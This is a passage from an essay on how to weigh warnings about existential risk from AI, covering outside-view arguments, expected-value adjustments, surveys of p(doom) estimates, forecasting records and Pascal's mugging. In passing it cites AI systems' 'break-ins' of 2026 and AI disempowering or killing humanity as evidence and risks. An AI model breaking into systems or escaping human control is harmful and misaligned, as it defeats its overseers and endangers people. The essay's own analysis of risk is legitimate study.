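The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published Matthew Gray's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* in January 2017. Gray argues that looking like a crank is some evidence against a person, but that once a listener has heard the arguments, their quality matters much more. Many people have wrongly believed that they could fly, yet anyone who bet against the Wright brothers because of that record would have lost. Gray also suggests that a good objection should work better against false claims than against true ones. Ridicule fails this test, because people can laugh at a clown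 who says that 2 + 2 = 4 as easily as at one who says that 2 + 2 = 5. Similarly, if the plant scientist Norman Borlaug had predicted that he would save a billion lives, people could have dismissed him because hardly anyone ever does. People who reason this way will miss every "first", which Gray thinks is acceptable when a failed experiment does little harm, but not when it could be fatal.

The Wright brothers example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rule that wrongly dismisses two inventors but rightly dismisses a thousand cranks is still a good rule for people who cannot tell them apart. Gray's advice to judge the arguments helps only those who can judge them, and Alexander's point was that he could not do so in some fields. Gray's point about the consequences of wrongly dismissing a claim is harder to answer. Someone who wrongly dismissed the Wright brothers lost a bet and could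 change their mind after seeing the aeroplane.

Nobody can defer to others all the time, either. A person who weighted every opinion by how many people hold it would have to give Christianity about 31% credence and Islam about 25%. People who defer also have to choose whom to believe. Alexander could defer to professors of archaeology, and doctors can rely on institutions that sift medical studies. Cegłowski's listeners in 2016 might have supposed that AI researchers would tell them not to worry. But more than half of the AI researchers in the survey put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 10% or higher. Their skill at building AI may not make them good forecasters, but people who defer to them can no longer dismiss the danger.

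### Dangers that nobody can check

Garfinkel, who doubted in 2018 that work on AI gave people much leverage over the future, later found it odd that the dangers that worry this community most also tend to be the hardest to analyse. The philosopher Toby Ord, for example, ranks AI first among existential risks, ahead of engineered pandemics, with nuclear war and climate change lower down. Climate scientists have models they can test and evidence about earlier changes in temperature, whereas people who study an AI takeover rely on fuzzy analogies, ambiguous concepts and experience with systems that may be very unlike future ones.

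Garfinkel argues that when people first hear of a possible catastrophe, they might reasonably give it something like a 10% chance. About nine times out of ten, they would worry less if they understood it much better. So the dangers people can analyse move down their list of worries, while the others stay near the top. Fear of AI may have lasted because nobody could check whether it was justified.

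This would explain the ranking without making it irrational. Suppose a clearer understanding of the risk has a 90% chance of lowering the probability to 1% and a 10% chance of raising it to 91%. The average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%, so 10% is the right figure until then. Garfinkel agrees that a person can sensibly worry about AI more than about other risks while expecting it not to be a major problem.

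The problem is that the initial 10% estimate may have been too high. If it was, research has since corrected it for climate change, but nothing has corrected it to the same extent for AI. Garfinkel starts from a low probability and wants others to give him reasons to raise it. Others ask how the world would look different if AI were *not* going to kill everyone, as if they had started near 50% and needed evidence to lower their estimate. Because the evidence is so poor, both will probably stay close to where they started.

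Distrust of clever reasoning also applies to reassuring arguments. Suppose an analysis puts some risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake, in which case the risk would be 5%. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 0.01 × 0.05, or one in 2,000, which is 500 times the original figure.

### Karnofsky's adjustment

In *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explains how to treat a high estimate that rests on little evidence. He was answering donors who thought that charities trying to prevent extinction must be the best ones, since saving humanity is worth so much that any imaginable chance of success would justify donating. Karnofsky compares a restaurant that has three reviews averaging five stars with one that has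 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would rightly choose the second, because few restaurants deserve five stars and three reviews are not enough to show that the first one does.

The adjustment combines the estimate with a prior, which is what one would have expected before seeing the estimate. If the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a bell curve, the best guess is a weighted average of the estimate and the prior's mean, with each weighted by one divided by the square of its standard deviation. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, wrote up the mathematics for GiveWell.

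Suppose donations have an average value of 0 in some unit, with a standard deviation of 1, and somebody estimates that a particular donation is worth 10. If the error in the estimate also has a standard deviation of 1, the prior and the estimate count equally, and the answer is 5. If the error has a standard deviation of 10, the answer is

(1 × 0 + 1/100 × 10) / (1 + 1/100) = 10/101, or about 0.1.

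So the donor should ignore 99% of the estimate. A larger estimate can end up even smaller after the adjustment. For example, an estimate of 100 with an error of 100 shrinks to about 0.01, which is why Karnofsky thinks the adjustment protects people from a Pascal's mugging.

Ord replied in the comments that one should certainly adjust estimates, but that a bell curve is the wrong prior for such cases. With the prior above, a donation worth 10 would be rarer than one in a billion trillion, and extreme cases seem to be more common than that. Suppose instead that one donation in 1,000 is worth 10 and the rest are worth nothing. If the error has a standard deviation of 2, the bell curve cuts an estimate of 10 to 2, while the new prior leaves it at almost 10. If the standard deviation is 10, however, the new prior cuts the estimate to about 0.02. The shape of the prior therefore matters a lot when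 there is fairly good evidence for an unusual claim, but a different prior does not make a wild guess credible, at least when the possible gains have a limit.

Karnofsky's adjustment applies to the value of an action, not to the probability of a catastrophe. He has agreed that it does not rule out charities that work on existential risk. The more somebody asks of him, the more evidence he wants, which fits the scale that runs from attention to prohibition.

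### One long chain or many weak reasons

Karnofsky later described the same caution without bell curves, in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker builds one model, makes a best guess at each step and accepts the conclusion. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives and limits each one's influence according to how reliable it seems.

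In his example, one charity vaccinates children and another does research that might help humanity colonise space. A sequence thinker who doubts the second charity's figures might cut them by 95% for speculation, 75% for doubts about competence, 80% for the opinion of experts and 95% for the poor record of similar charities, which divides the estimate by 8,000. The second charity can still win if the initial value given to colonising space was large enough. A cluster thinker counts the huge estimate as one uncertain point in the second charity's favour, whether the charity is estimated to be ten times better or 100,000 times better. The first charity wins because it has several points in its favour that are more reliable.

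Karnofsky has a good answer to Chappell's challenge to say which premise is false. He says he sometimes gives an argument little weight even when he sees no problem with it. To change his mind, people have to make the argument less uncertain, and it isn't enough that nobody has found a flaw.

One way to do that is to find unrelated reasons for the same conclusion. GiveWell used the same mathematics to illustrate the value of examining a charity from different angles. In the example above, an estimate of 10 with an error of 10 was reduced to 0.1. A hundred independent estimates of that quality, averaging 10, would raise the result to 5. But if the estimates came from a hundred people who had all read the same mistaken book, their agreement would add almost nothing.

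The case for worrying about AI looks better by this standard than it did when Cegłowski spoke. At that time, it depended heavily on thought experiments from a small group of people. The break-ins of 2026 are a different kind of evidence, and so is the alarm among people who build AI systems and might profit from playing down the danger. These reasons are still not fully independent, because many of those people were influenced early on by the same thought experiments.

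Karnofsky thinks long chains of reasoning are better for finding new ideas, and for discussion, because other people can see the assumptions. He also thinks the world probably has too few such chains. On this view, it was reasonable to discover the problem of AI risk through an abstract argument, but it would be unwise to ban a technology because of that argument alone.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

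People who distrust warnings often say that history is full of scares that came to nothing. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Hansen and Tickner checked 88 health and environmental cases that someone had described as over-regulation or a needless scare. They counted a case as a false alarm if regulators had acted against the suspected risk, for instance with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67%, that the risk was not real.

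| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Passive smoking and lung cancer |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

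The other three false alarms were a warning label on the sweetener saccharin, American limits on irradiating food, and extra planting of maize in 1971 against a crop disease that did much less damage than officials expected.

The swine flu scare of 1976 shows how convincing a false alarm can be. That January, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill, and one died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic. One theory held that major flu epidemics came every eleven years, with the next due in 1977. Another held that deadly strains returned after sixty or seventy years. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic. These arguments all relied on the same few epidemics, so together they were weaker than they seemed. President Ford's experts voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, and officials stopped the programme over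 a possible link to a rare nerve disease after about 40 million people had had the vaccine.

Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, and the formula for false and missed alarms supports them. The programme and the lawsuits that followed cost roughly $225 million, while the 1957 flu pandemic had cost the United States $7 billion. If the vaccine would have prevented a similar pandemic, vaccinating was the better choice as long as the probability of that pandemic was above 225/7,225, or about 3%. This calculation leaves out deaths from both the vaccine and the flu, and the 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans. The planners' clearer mistake was not following a committee member's suggestion to make the vaccine and store it until they knew more.

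Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Their count is good evidence that people who complain about needless scares are often wrong, since critics had listed acid rain and the ozone hole as false alarms. It is much weaker evidence that warnings are usually right, because the 88 cases are warnings that critics complained about rather than a sample of all warnings, and 32 of them have no verdict. To judge whether to believe a warning, rather than how regulators behave, we should also count mistaken warnings that led to no regulation, such as the one about MMR. If all eleven unregulated alarms were mistaken, there would be fifteen false warnings and 28 real risks.

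The paper itself suggests that false alarms are rare partly because regulators try so hard to avoid them. If so, acting on weaker evidence would produce more false alarms, and the past record would not show how many more. The European Environment Agency's first volume, *Late lessons from early warnings*, has the opposite slant, because all of its cases are missed alarms, including some where people ignored warnings that were "loud and late". Its editors asked industry for examples of false alarms but received none they thought suitable.

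### Which past cases are similar?

None of these cases involved a danger to the whole human species. Cegłowski compares AI alarm with doomsday cults, which have always been wrong about the end of the world. Gray prefers to compare AI with inventions and turning points such as farming and industry, which did transform the world. A toxicologist would compare it with asbestos. Each comparison partly fits, and choosing between them requires an opinion about what AI is like. The outside view was supposed to let us avoid that question.

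Even if we class warnings about AI with failed prophecies of doom, the probability of disaster isn't zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple formula for people who know nothing else, gives an event that has failed to happen *n* times in a row a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) the next time. That is about 2% after fifty failed prophecies and 0.1% after a thousand. Survivors would also find only failed prophecies of human extinction, however dangerous the past had been, because nobody would be alive to count one that came true.

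The record of past scares is useful to people who cannot judge the arguments about AI for themselves. It gives them a reason to look for evidence from people who did not get their ideas from the same source, and not to change their lives or support a ban because of one clever essay. But they cannot learn from it how AI systems will behave. Cegłowski's talk opens with the physicists who wondered in 1945 whether an atomic test would set the atmosphere on fire. They understood nuclear reactions well enough to calculate that the test had a satisfactory margin of safety, rather than rely on the fact that no earlier explosion had ignited the atmosphere. Nobody understands AI well enough to make such a calculation for superintelligence.

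## Can a probability that nobody can check guide a decision?

People who worry about AI have no calculation like the one physicists had in 1945, so researchers have asked them, and many others, to guess the probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. This guess is nicknamed p(doom). The answers range from 0% to 100%, and nobody can check them afterwards, because a catastrophe might leave no survivors, and if no catastrophe happens, a person who said 10% can still claim to have been right.

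### What different groups answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. Of these, 1,321 estimated the chance that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting events over short periods) spent months trying to persuade one another. It presented the results in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. In 2023 the Institute repeated the exercise with eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics, described in *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*.

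Two newer studies used the question from Grace and colleagues. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from an audience at Harvard University. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked AI systems the question.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
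| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Worried group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 25% before the debate, 20% after |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 0.10% before, 0.12% after |
| Harvard audience, before the event | Nearly the same as the AI researchers | Between 40% and 60% |
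| 241 language models, November 2026 | The same as the AI researchers | 10% |

The AI researchers' median answer was 5%, but their mean was 16.2%, about three times as high, because a minority gave very high answers. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Both summaries are reasonable. The median shows what a typical researcher thinks, and the mean is the probability a reader should use after deciding to trust a researcher picked at random.

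Small changes of wording also matter. When Grace and colleagues asked a different 661 researchers how likely humans' inability to control advanced AI was to cause a catastrophe, the median answer was 10%. That is higher than the median for AI causing a catastrophe in any way, which is inconsistent because losing control is only one of those ways. This resembles the conjunction fallacy, although no individual contradicted themselves, since each saw only one version of the question. The researchers were just as inconsistent about timing. One group gave machines an even chance of beating humans at every task by 2047, while another gave them an even chance of beating humans at every occupation only by 2116.

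The format in which people give a probability can greatly change their estimate. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the Forecasting Research Institute got a median estimate of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up, it first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, then asked for an answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal points out that at least one of these answers must be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Grace and colleagues think that AI researchers' training with numbers may protect them from some of this effect.

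Sometimes a percentage reported as a probability measures something else. The Institute asked experts on its LEAP panel what share of the panel would later say that a "rapid" scenario had best matched events, and their average answer was 23%. The Institute first reported this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after readers complained, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

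The Harvard figure mostly reflects who goes to an event about AI risk. The researchers' survey has a milder version of this problem, since only 15% of the people contacted took part. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that this had skewed the results and found no large effect. The language models agreed with one another much more closely than the researchers did, but Kauk does not treat them as 241 independent judges. They have probably learned from many of the same texts, including published surveys, and 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. More expensive models gave somewhat higher figures, but this is very weak evidence about the danger.

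### Why debate does not bring the figures together

In the 2023 debate, the sceptics spent a median of 80 hours and the worried group 31, and both could summarise the other side's case well. They also agreed on a good deal, including a roughly 90% chance that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the sceptics expected the world to keep changing slowly, while the worried group pointed to the large mammals that died out after humans reached their continents as a precedent. The Institute looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and narrow the gap between the groups. Learning the answer to one of the best questions would close only about 5% of that gap on average.

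Much of the disagreement was about speed. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. When the Institute asked about the chance of extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years, the sceptics gave 30% and the worried group 40%. Someone who expects trouble in 2450 has little reason to restrict AI now, so the groups still disagreed widely about anything a government might do. The 20% also doesn't represent any wider population, because the worried participants were recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by other effective altruists.

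One commenter on the results thought that if a long argument fails to persuade intelligent people with a good record of prediction, it is probably not strong enough to overcome the usual doubts about long arguments. This is a fair criticism of the worried side, and close to Karnofsky's view of long chains of reasoning. But the sceptics failed to persuade too, and their case also rested on an assumption about how the world usually works.

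### Smaller catastrophes get larger numbers

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk in the five years to late 2030. They used a Delphi study, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Assuming no new safeguards, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, falling to 12% if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions.

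These figures look much more alarming than the tournament's, but "catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. We also can't add up the 18 probabilities, because the same disaster might count under several headings. Saeri and colleagues say that the figures summarise what experts believe and are not tested frequencies.

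A number can easily lose its context when people quote it. Saeri and colleagues write that forecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, but that was the AI experts' median. The superforecasters' median was about an eighth of that.

In the Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, superforecasters gave a 70% chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The experts gave 62%. But superforecasters have been much more doubtful than experts that AI will kill everyone.

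### Were the accurate forecasters more worried?

By 2025 the Institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, it found almost no relationship between forecasters' accuracy and their views on long-term risk. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Individually, they did much better than members of the public but did not beat a simple forecast that nothing would change.

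The experts did better on the questions about AI. On four tests of AI's abilities, they had given the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters had given them 9.7%. In July 2025, AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters had thought only 2.3% likely.

This is some evidence for taking the worried side more seriously, but experts also expected more than superforecasters from green technology, and their forecasts there were less accurate. Experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, and the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts expect a lot from whatever technology they study, and this happened to make their forecasts about AI more accurate.

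A person can also be right about how fast AI will improve and wrong about how dangerous it will be. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform humans at every task moved 13 years closer. Yet their median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. If the researchers had derived their risk estimates from their views about progress, we would expect those estimates to have changed more.

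### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not use these estimates at all, though they do not object to academics making them or private organisations relying on them. They say that a forecaster can defend a probability in only three ways, and that none of them works for extinction from AI.

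Estimating a probability by induction means counting similar past events. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from other drivers' accidents, and choosing different drivers might change the answer by 20%. For AI, people have suggested comparisons with extinct animals, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. But none of these comparisons helps much with the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build superintelligence and whether humans would lose control of it. Even plentiful data may not be enough. Researchers had found a pattern in over 13,000 terrorist attacks, and titotal extended it to an attack that killed everyone, which gave a probability of three in a billion over 50 years. titotal advises against taking this number seriously, because nobody knows whether the pattern holds for attacks so much larger than any that have happened.

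Deduction means working out the probability from a theory. Astronomers can do this for asteroids because they have records of thousands of small impacts and understand how the size of an impact relates to its frequency. People have used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much computing power a human-level AI would need. Those estimates depend on much less certain assumptions, and even if one were correct, we still wouldn't know whether people could control the system.

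The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement. In the tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave extinction by 2100 a probability of 12% or more, and another quarter gave it 0.25% or less. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations and judged them to be speculation that anyone might offer. One explanation was that an AI might accidentally kill everyone by cooling the planet to make computers run faster.

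### Could we catch a forecaster who exaggerates?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's good record on other questions cannot show whether that person exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who each predict a different set of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1% whenever the true probability is below 1%.

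The Brier score, a common way to score forecasts, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. F is the better forecaster, but both would have to make about a trillion forecasts for F to have a 95% chance of a better Brier score than G. Under the logarithmic score, another common rule, they would need about a hundred million. The numbers are so large because G makes a mistake on only one event in a hundred, and then by less than one percentage point. F's average advantage under the Brier score is about 0.0000003 per forecast, which is tiny compared with the effect of luck.

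Experience can sometimes reveal this kind of exaggeration. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far in concluding that it never can, because their example has F and G spend nearly all their time on events that are not rare, and never on the same ones. Suppose we ask G about 1,000 events with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1%. If G says 1% each time, we should expect about ten of them to happen, but only about five will. If the true probabilities were one in a million, probably none would happen, and the exaggeration would be obvious. Insurers could run such a test on rare storms, but the lack of similar cases still prevents one for extinction from AI.

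They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in some circles a high p(doom) shows commitment to the cause. Forecasting also attracts people who worry about existential risk. This may well have raised the AI experts' estimates, but the superforecasters still gave a median of only 0.38%.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about scoring is less convincing. The logarithmic rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so they think unsure forecasters should report the high end of their range. But someone who thinks 1% and one in a million are equally likely to be right will get the best expected score by reporting the average of the two, about 0.5%. That is also the probability that person ought to hold, so reporting it doesn't exaggerate the risk.

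titotal describes another way to end up too high. A friend who knows nothing about volcanoes is asked for the chance of a giant eruption at Yellowstone within 50 years. Not wanting to sound overconfident, the friend says 5%, when the scientific estimate is about one in 14,000. Bensinger made a similar appeal to humility when objecting to Carlsmith's 5%, and so does Chappell's argument. We can be very unsure how likely something is and still be confident that it will not happen. With Yellowstone, though, geologists have a record of past eruptions to correct the friend, and there is no such record for superintelligence.

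### "We cannot know" does not mean "it will be fine"

Even if every p(doom) is only a guess, governments still have to decide what to do. People who refuse to give a number tend to use words such as "remote" or "serious" instead, which are also estimates, but vaguer. Two officials can agree that a risk is small when one means 5% and the other means one in a million. Defenders of forecasting say that numbers expose such misunderstandings and show how people respond to news. If an AI system's break-in raises one person's estimate from 0.1% to 1% but leaves another's at 10%, the second person had probably expected something like it. This is a good reason to collect estimates, though it does not make any of them accurate.

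The economist Tyler Cowen would rather do without such probabilities. In *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, he argued that nobody could foresee the consequences of the printing press or fossil fuels at the start, and nobody can foresee the consequences of AI now. He considered extinction a distant possibility, like every other future people might imagine. He also argued that people who debate AI for long enough become pessimistic, because destruction is much easier to describe than a world that works. He concluded that society should go ahead with AI.

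Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (MR is Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution). The fallacy is to conclude that everything will be fine because the situation is completely uncertain. If astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching the Earth, people would still have reason to worry, even though nobody would know what was going to happen.

Alexander considers three ways to rescue the argument. The first is to start with a low probability because very few things ever kill humanity. None of a hundred major inventions has wiped out humanity, but Alexander counts about a dozen times when a more intelligent human-like species replaced its predecessor. Choosing between these comparisons requires an argument, which Cowen had not given. The second is to consider extinction unlikely because it is only one of a hundred possible outcomes. By that reasoning,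 thinking of more things that the aliens might want would make the starship safer. The third is to treat whatever nobody can prove as having no chance of happening. Doctors made this mistake when they said that there was no evidence of the new coronavirus spreading between people, because nobody had yet studied the question.

Cowen's point about pessimism is stronger than Alexander allows, because people imagine a vivid disaster more easily than the many adjustments that might prevent it, just as added detail can make a story more convincing. But if nobody can foresee what AI will do, Cowen cannot foresee that going ahead with AI will turn out well.

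Alexander, who put the risk at 33%, also overstates the case by arguing that someone with no information about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. That might work for a meaningless question, but not for the future of humanity, because "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes very little" cannot each have a 50% chance. Total ignorance does not give us a probability, so we still have to look at what is known about AI.

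### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a general formula for how far a possible mistake should raise a reassuring estimate. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report's estimate of the risk of a catastrophe is one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a flaw then contributes one in a million to the total risk, a thousand times the report's own figure.

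A one-in-a-thousand chance of error is not a harsh assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, editors would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers. People make mistakes even when the stakes are high. In 1954 the designers of an American nuclear test expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium.

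Another of their examples is a particle collider at Brookhaven, which some people feared might turn the Earth into an exotic kind of matter. Physicists put the risk at less than two in a billion a year, using an argument of about thirty steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one. The argument did have a gap. The physicists had relied on the survival of planets and stars despite natural collisions of the same kind, but if the Earth had not survived, nobody would have been there to notice. The collider ran for five years before anyone corrected this. The corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion a year, so a flawed argument for safety does not mean the danger is real.

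Applied to AI, the formula raises very low estimates. Suppose a superforecaster puts the chance of extinction at 0.38%, but allows a 10% chance that the reasoning behind that figure is unsound, in which case they would say 5%. The estimate becomes 0.9 × 0.38% + 0.1 × 5%, or about 0.84%, more than twice the original. The formula also lowers very high estimates. Someone who is 95% sure of extinction, but allows a 20% chance of being badly mistaken and would then say 5%, should come down to 77%.

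The weak point is the 5%, which is another guess. Ord and colleagues say that the probability of disaster when the argument fails is the hardest part to estimate. The formula can show that a claim of one chance in a billion is not believable, but we cannot use it to decide whether the right figure is 0.1% or 10%.

Some people have objected that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel out. It is harder to say that the risks cancel out for superintelligence, because people have described plausible ways in which building it could be disastrous.

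A second argument for safety that does not depend on the first would help. The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, the main test case in *Probing the Improbable*, had one. Physicists had argued that any black holes the collider produced would evaporate at once. They also argued that if such black holes lasted and could quickly destroy the Earth, cosmic rays would already have produced enough of them to destroy dense stars that astronomers can still see. Even if one argument fails, the other may hold. Ord and colleagues still wanted further analysis because the stakes were so high. Nobody has even one such argument for the safety of superintelligence.

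### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, illustrates this with a six-sided die that we have only partly seen. One side has a star, two are blank, and we have not seen the other three. Judging by the sides we have seen, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one of the six sides definitely has a star, so the evidence supports a star to a degree of 1/6, which Lohn calls Belief. Two sides are definitely blank, so up to four could have stars. Lohn calls this upper limit Plausibility, and it equals 1 minus the evidence against a star, or 4/6.

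Lohn suggests describing an expert's view of AI with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that there will be a catastrophe (C), certainty that there will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, and Plausibility is 1 − N. To get a probability, Lohn leaves out the ignorance and calculates C / (C + N).

| | C | N | I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
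| Second expert | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.25 | 0.001 | 0.997 |

Two experts could both answer 25% in a survey. The first claims to know everything relevant and thinks the outcome is a matter of chance, like rolling a die when you can see every side. The second knows almost nothing. The first would learn little from more research, but a government that listened to the second would have a strong reason to pay for research before doing much else.

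People can also give very different probabilities when they agree about the evidence for a catastrophe. Lohn shows that the sceptics and the worried group in the 2023 debate, whose initial probabilities differed by a factor of 250, could in theory have had the same Belief, 0.0005. The sceptics would have had much more evidence that things would turn out well, and the worried group much more ignorance. We do not know whether they did, because the Institute did not ask. Lohn wants officials to ask not only the usual question but also how strong the evidence is that a catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

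Those are good questions, but the formula C / (C + N) is less reliable, because it assumes that what we don't know resembles what we do know. That assumption is natural enough for a die, but splitting the second expert's ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would give a probability of about 50% instead of 25%. And for an expert with a little evidence for a catastrophe and none against it (C = 0.2, N = 0, I = 0.8), the formula would give a probability of 100%, which nobody would accept.

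Combining experts' estimates is also awkward. If one expert assigns 15% to catastrophe, another assigns 20%, and both assign the rest to safety, one standard rule gives a Plausibility of about 4%. Another gives 32% because it treats disagreement between experts as ignorance. Lohn admits that the choice of rule can produce strange results, and that experts would still be guessing at the three numbers they supplied.

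High Plausibility cannot justify action by itself. If nobody had any evidence about the cult's demon, its arrival would have a Plausibility of 1 and a Belief of 0. The case for taking AI more seriously than the demon has to rest on Belief, which requires evidence such as the behaviour of real systems.

### Decisions that do not need an exact figure

Whether a rough probability is good enough depends on the decision, because the threshold for acting depends on how bad it would be to ignore a real danger compared with acting on a false alarm. Suppose that ignoring a real danger would be 10,000 times as bad as wasting money on a research programme, and that the research would work. The threshold is then about 0.01%. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% and the worried group's 20% are both above it, so both groups can support the programme without settling their disagreement. Only people whose estimates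 are below the threshold, such as the graduates who answered 1 in 30 million, would refuse.

If missing a real danger were only 50 times as bad as imposing an unnecessary restriction, the threshold would rise to about 2%, which is between the superforecasters' 0.38% and the AI experts' 3%. The choice would then depend on which group is right, which nobody can check.

The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 gave widely varying estimates of the risk, but 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. Of those surveyed, 35% said they would be most optimistic about humanity's future if AI progress were slower, and 38% if it were faster.

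## Does a small chance of an enormous loss justify action?

How likely a danger must be to justify action depends on the stakes, so someone who puts a high enough value on humanity's future can justify acting on any chance of losing it, however small. A much older argument about God has the same problem.

### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence even if they doubt it, because faith requires little sacrifice and the reward if God exists is infinite. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so faith has a higher expected value than any worldly pleasure. One standard criticism, which *Thresholds for Pascal's mugging* repeats, is that this reasoning can support any conclusion. A god who sends only atheists to heaven is improbable but possible, so atheism would also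 have infinite expected value, and we couldn't use expected value to choose between the two.

In 2007 Yudkowsky described a version without infinity and called it Pascal's mugging. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's telling, an unarmed mugger asks Pascal for his wallet and promises him twice the money tomorrow. Pascal doesn't believe him. The mugger replies that if there is any chance above zero that he is honest, some finite reward would make the deal worthwhile, and he keeps raising the offer until Pascal gives in at 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life.

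Pascal could answer the mugger by believing him less as the promise grows, which is how Karnofsky's adjustment protects donors. This works only if the probability falls at least as fast as the reward rises, and Yudkowsky worried that under one standard rule it doesn't. The rule halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra binary digit in its description, so twenty extra digits make it about a million times less probable. But a few more symbols can turn a large number into one with more digits than there are atoms in the universe, so a mugger can make a threat unimaginably worse while making it only slightly more complicated. If someone combined this rule with expected value, every choice they made, even what to have for lunch, would depend on the most far-fetched scenarios they could think of.

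### The devil's tickets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every alternative to expected value also has an unpleasant consequence. In its example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 0.1% chance of not working. The swap seems well worth it. The devil then offers a hundred years for another small reduction in the chance that the ticket works, and keeps making such offers, multiplying the years by ten each time.

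| Trades made | Happy years if the ticket works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10 billion | 99% |
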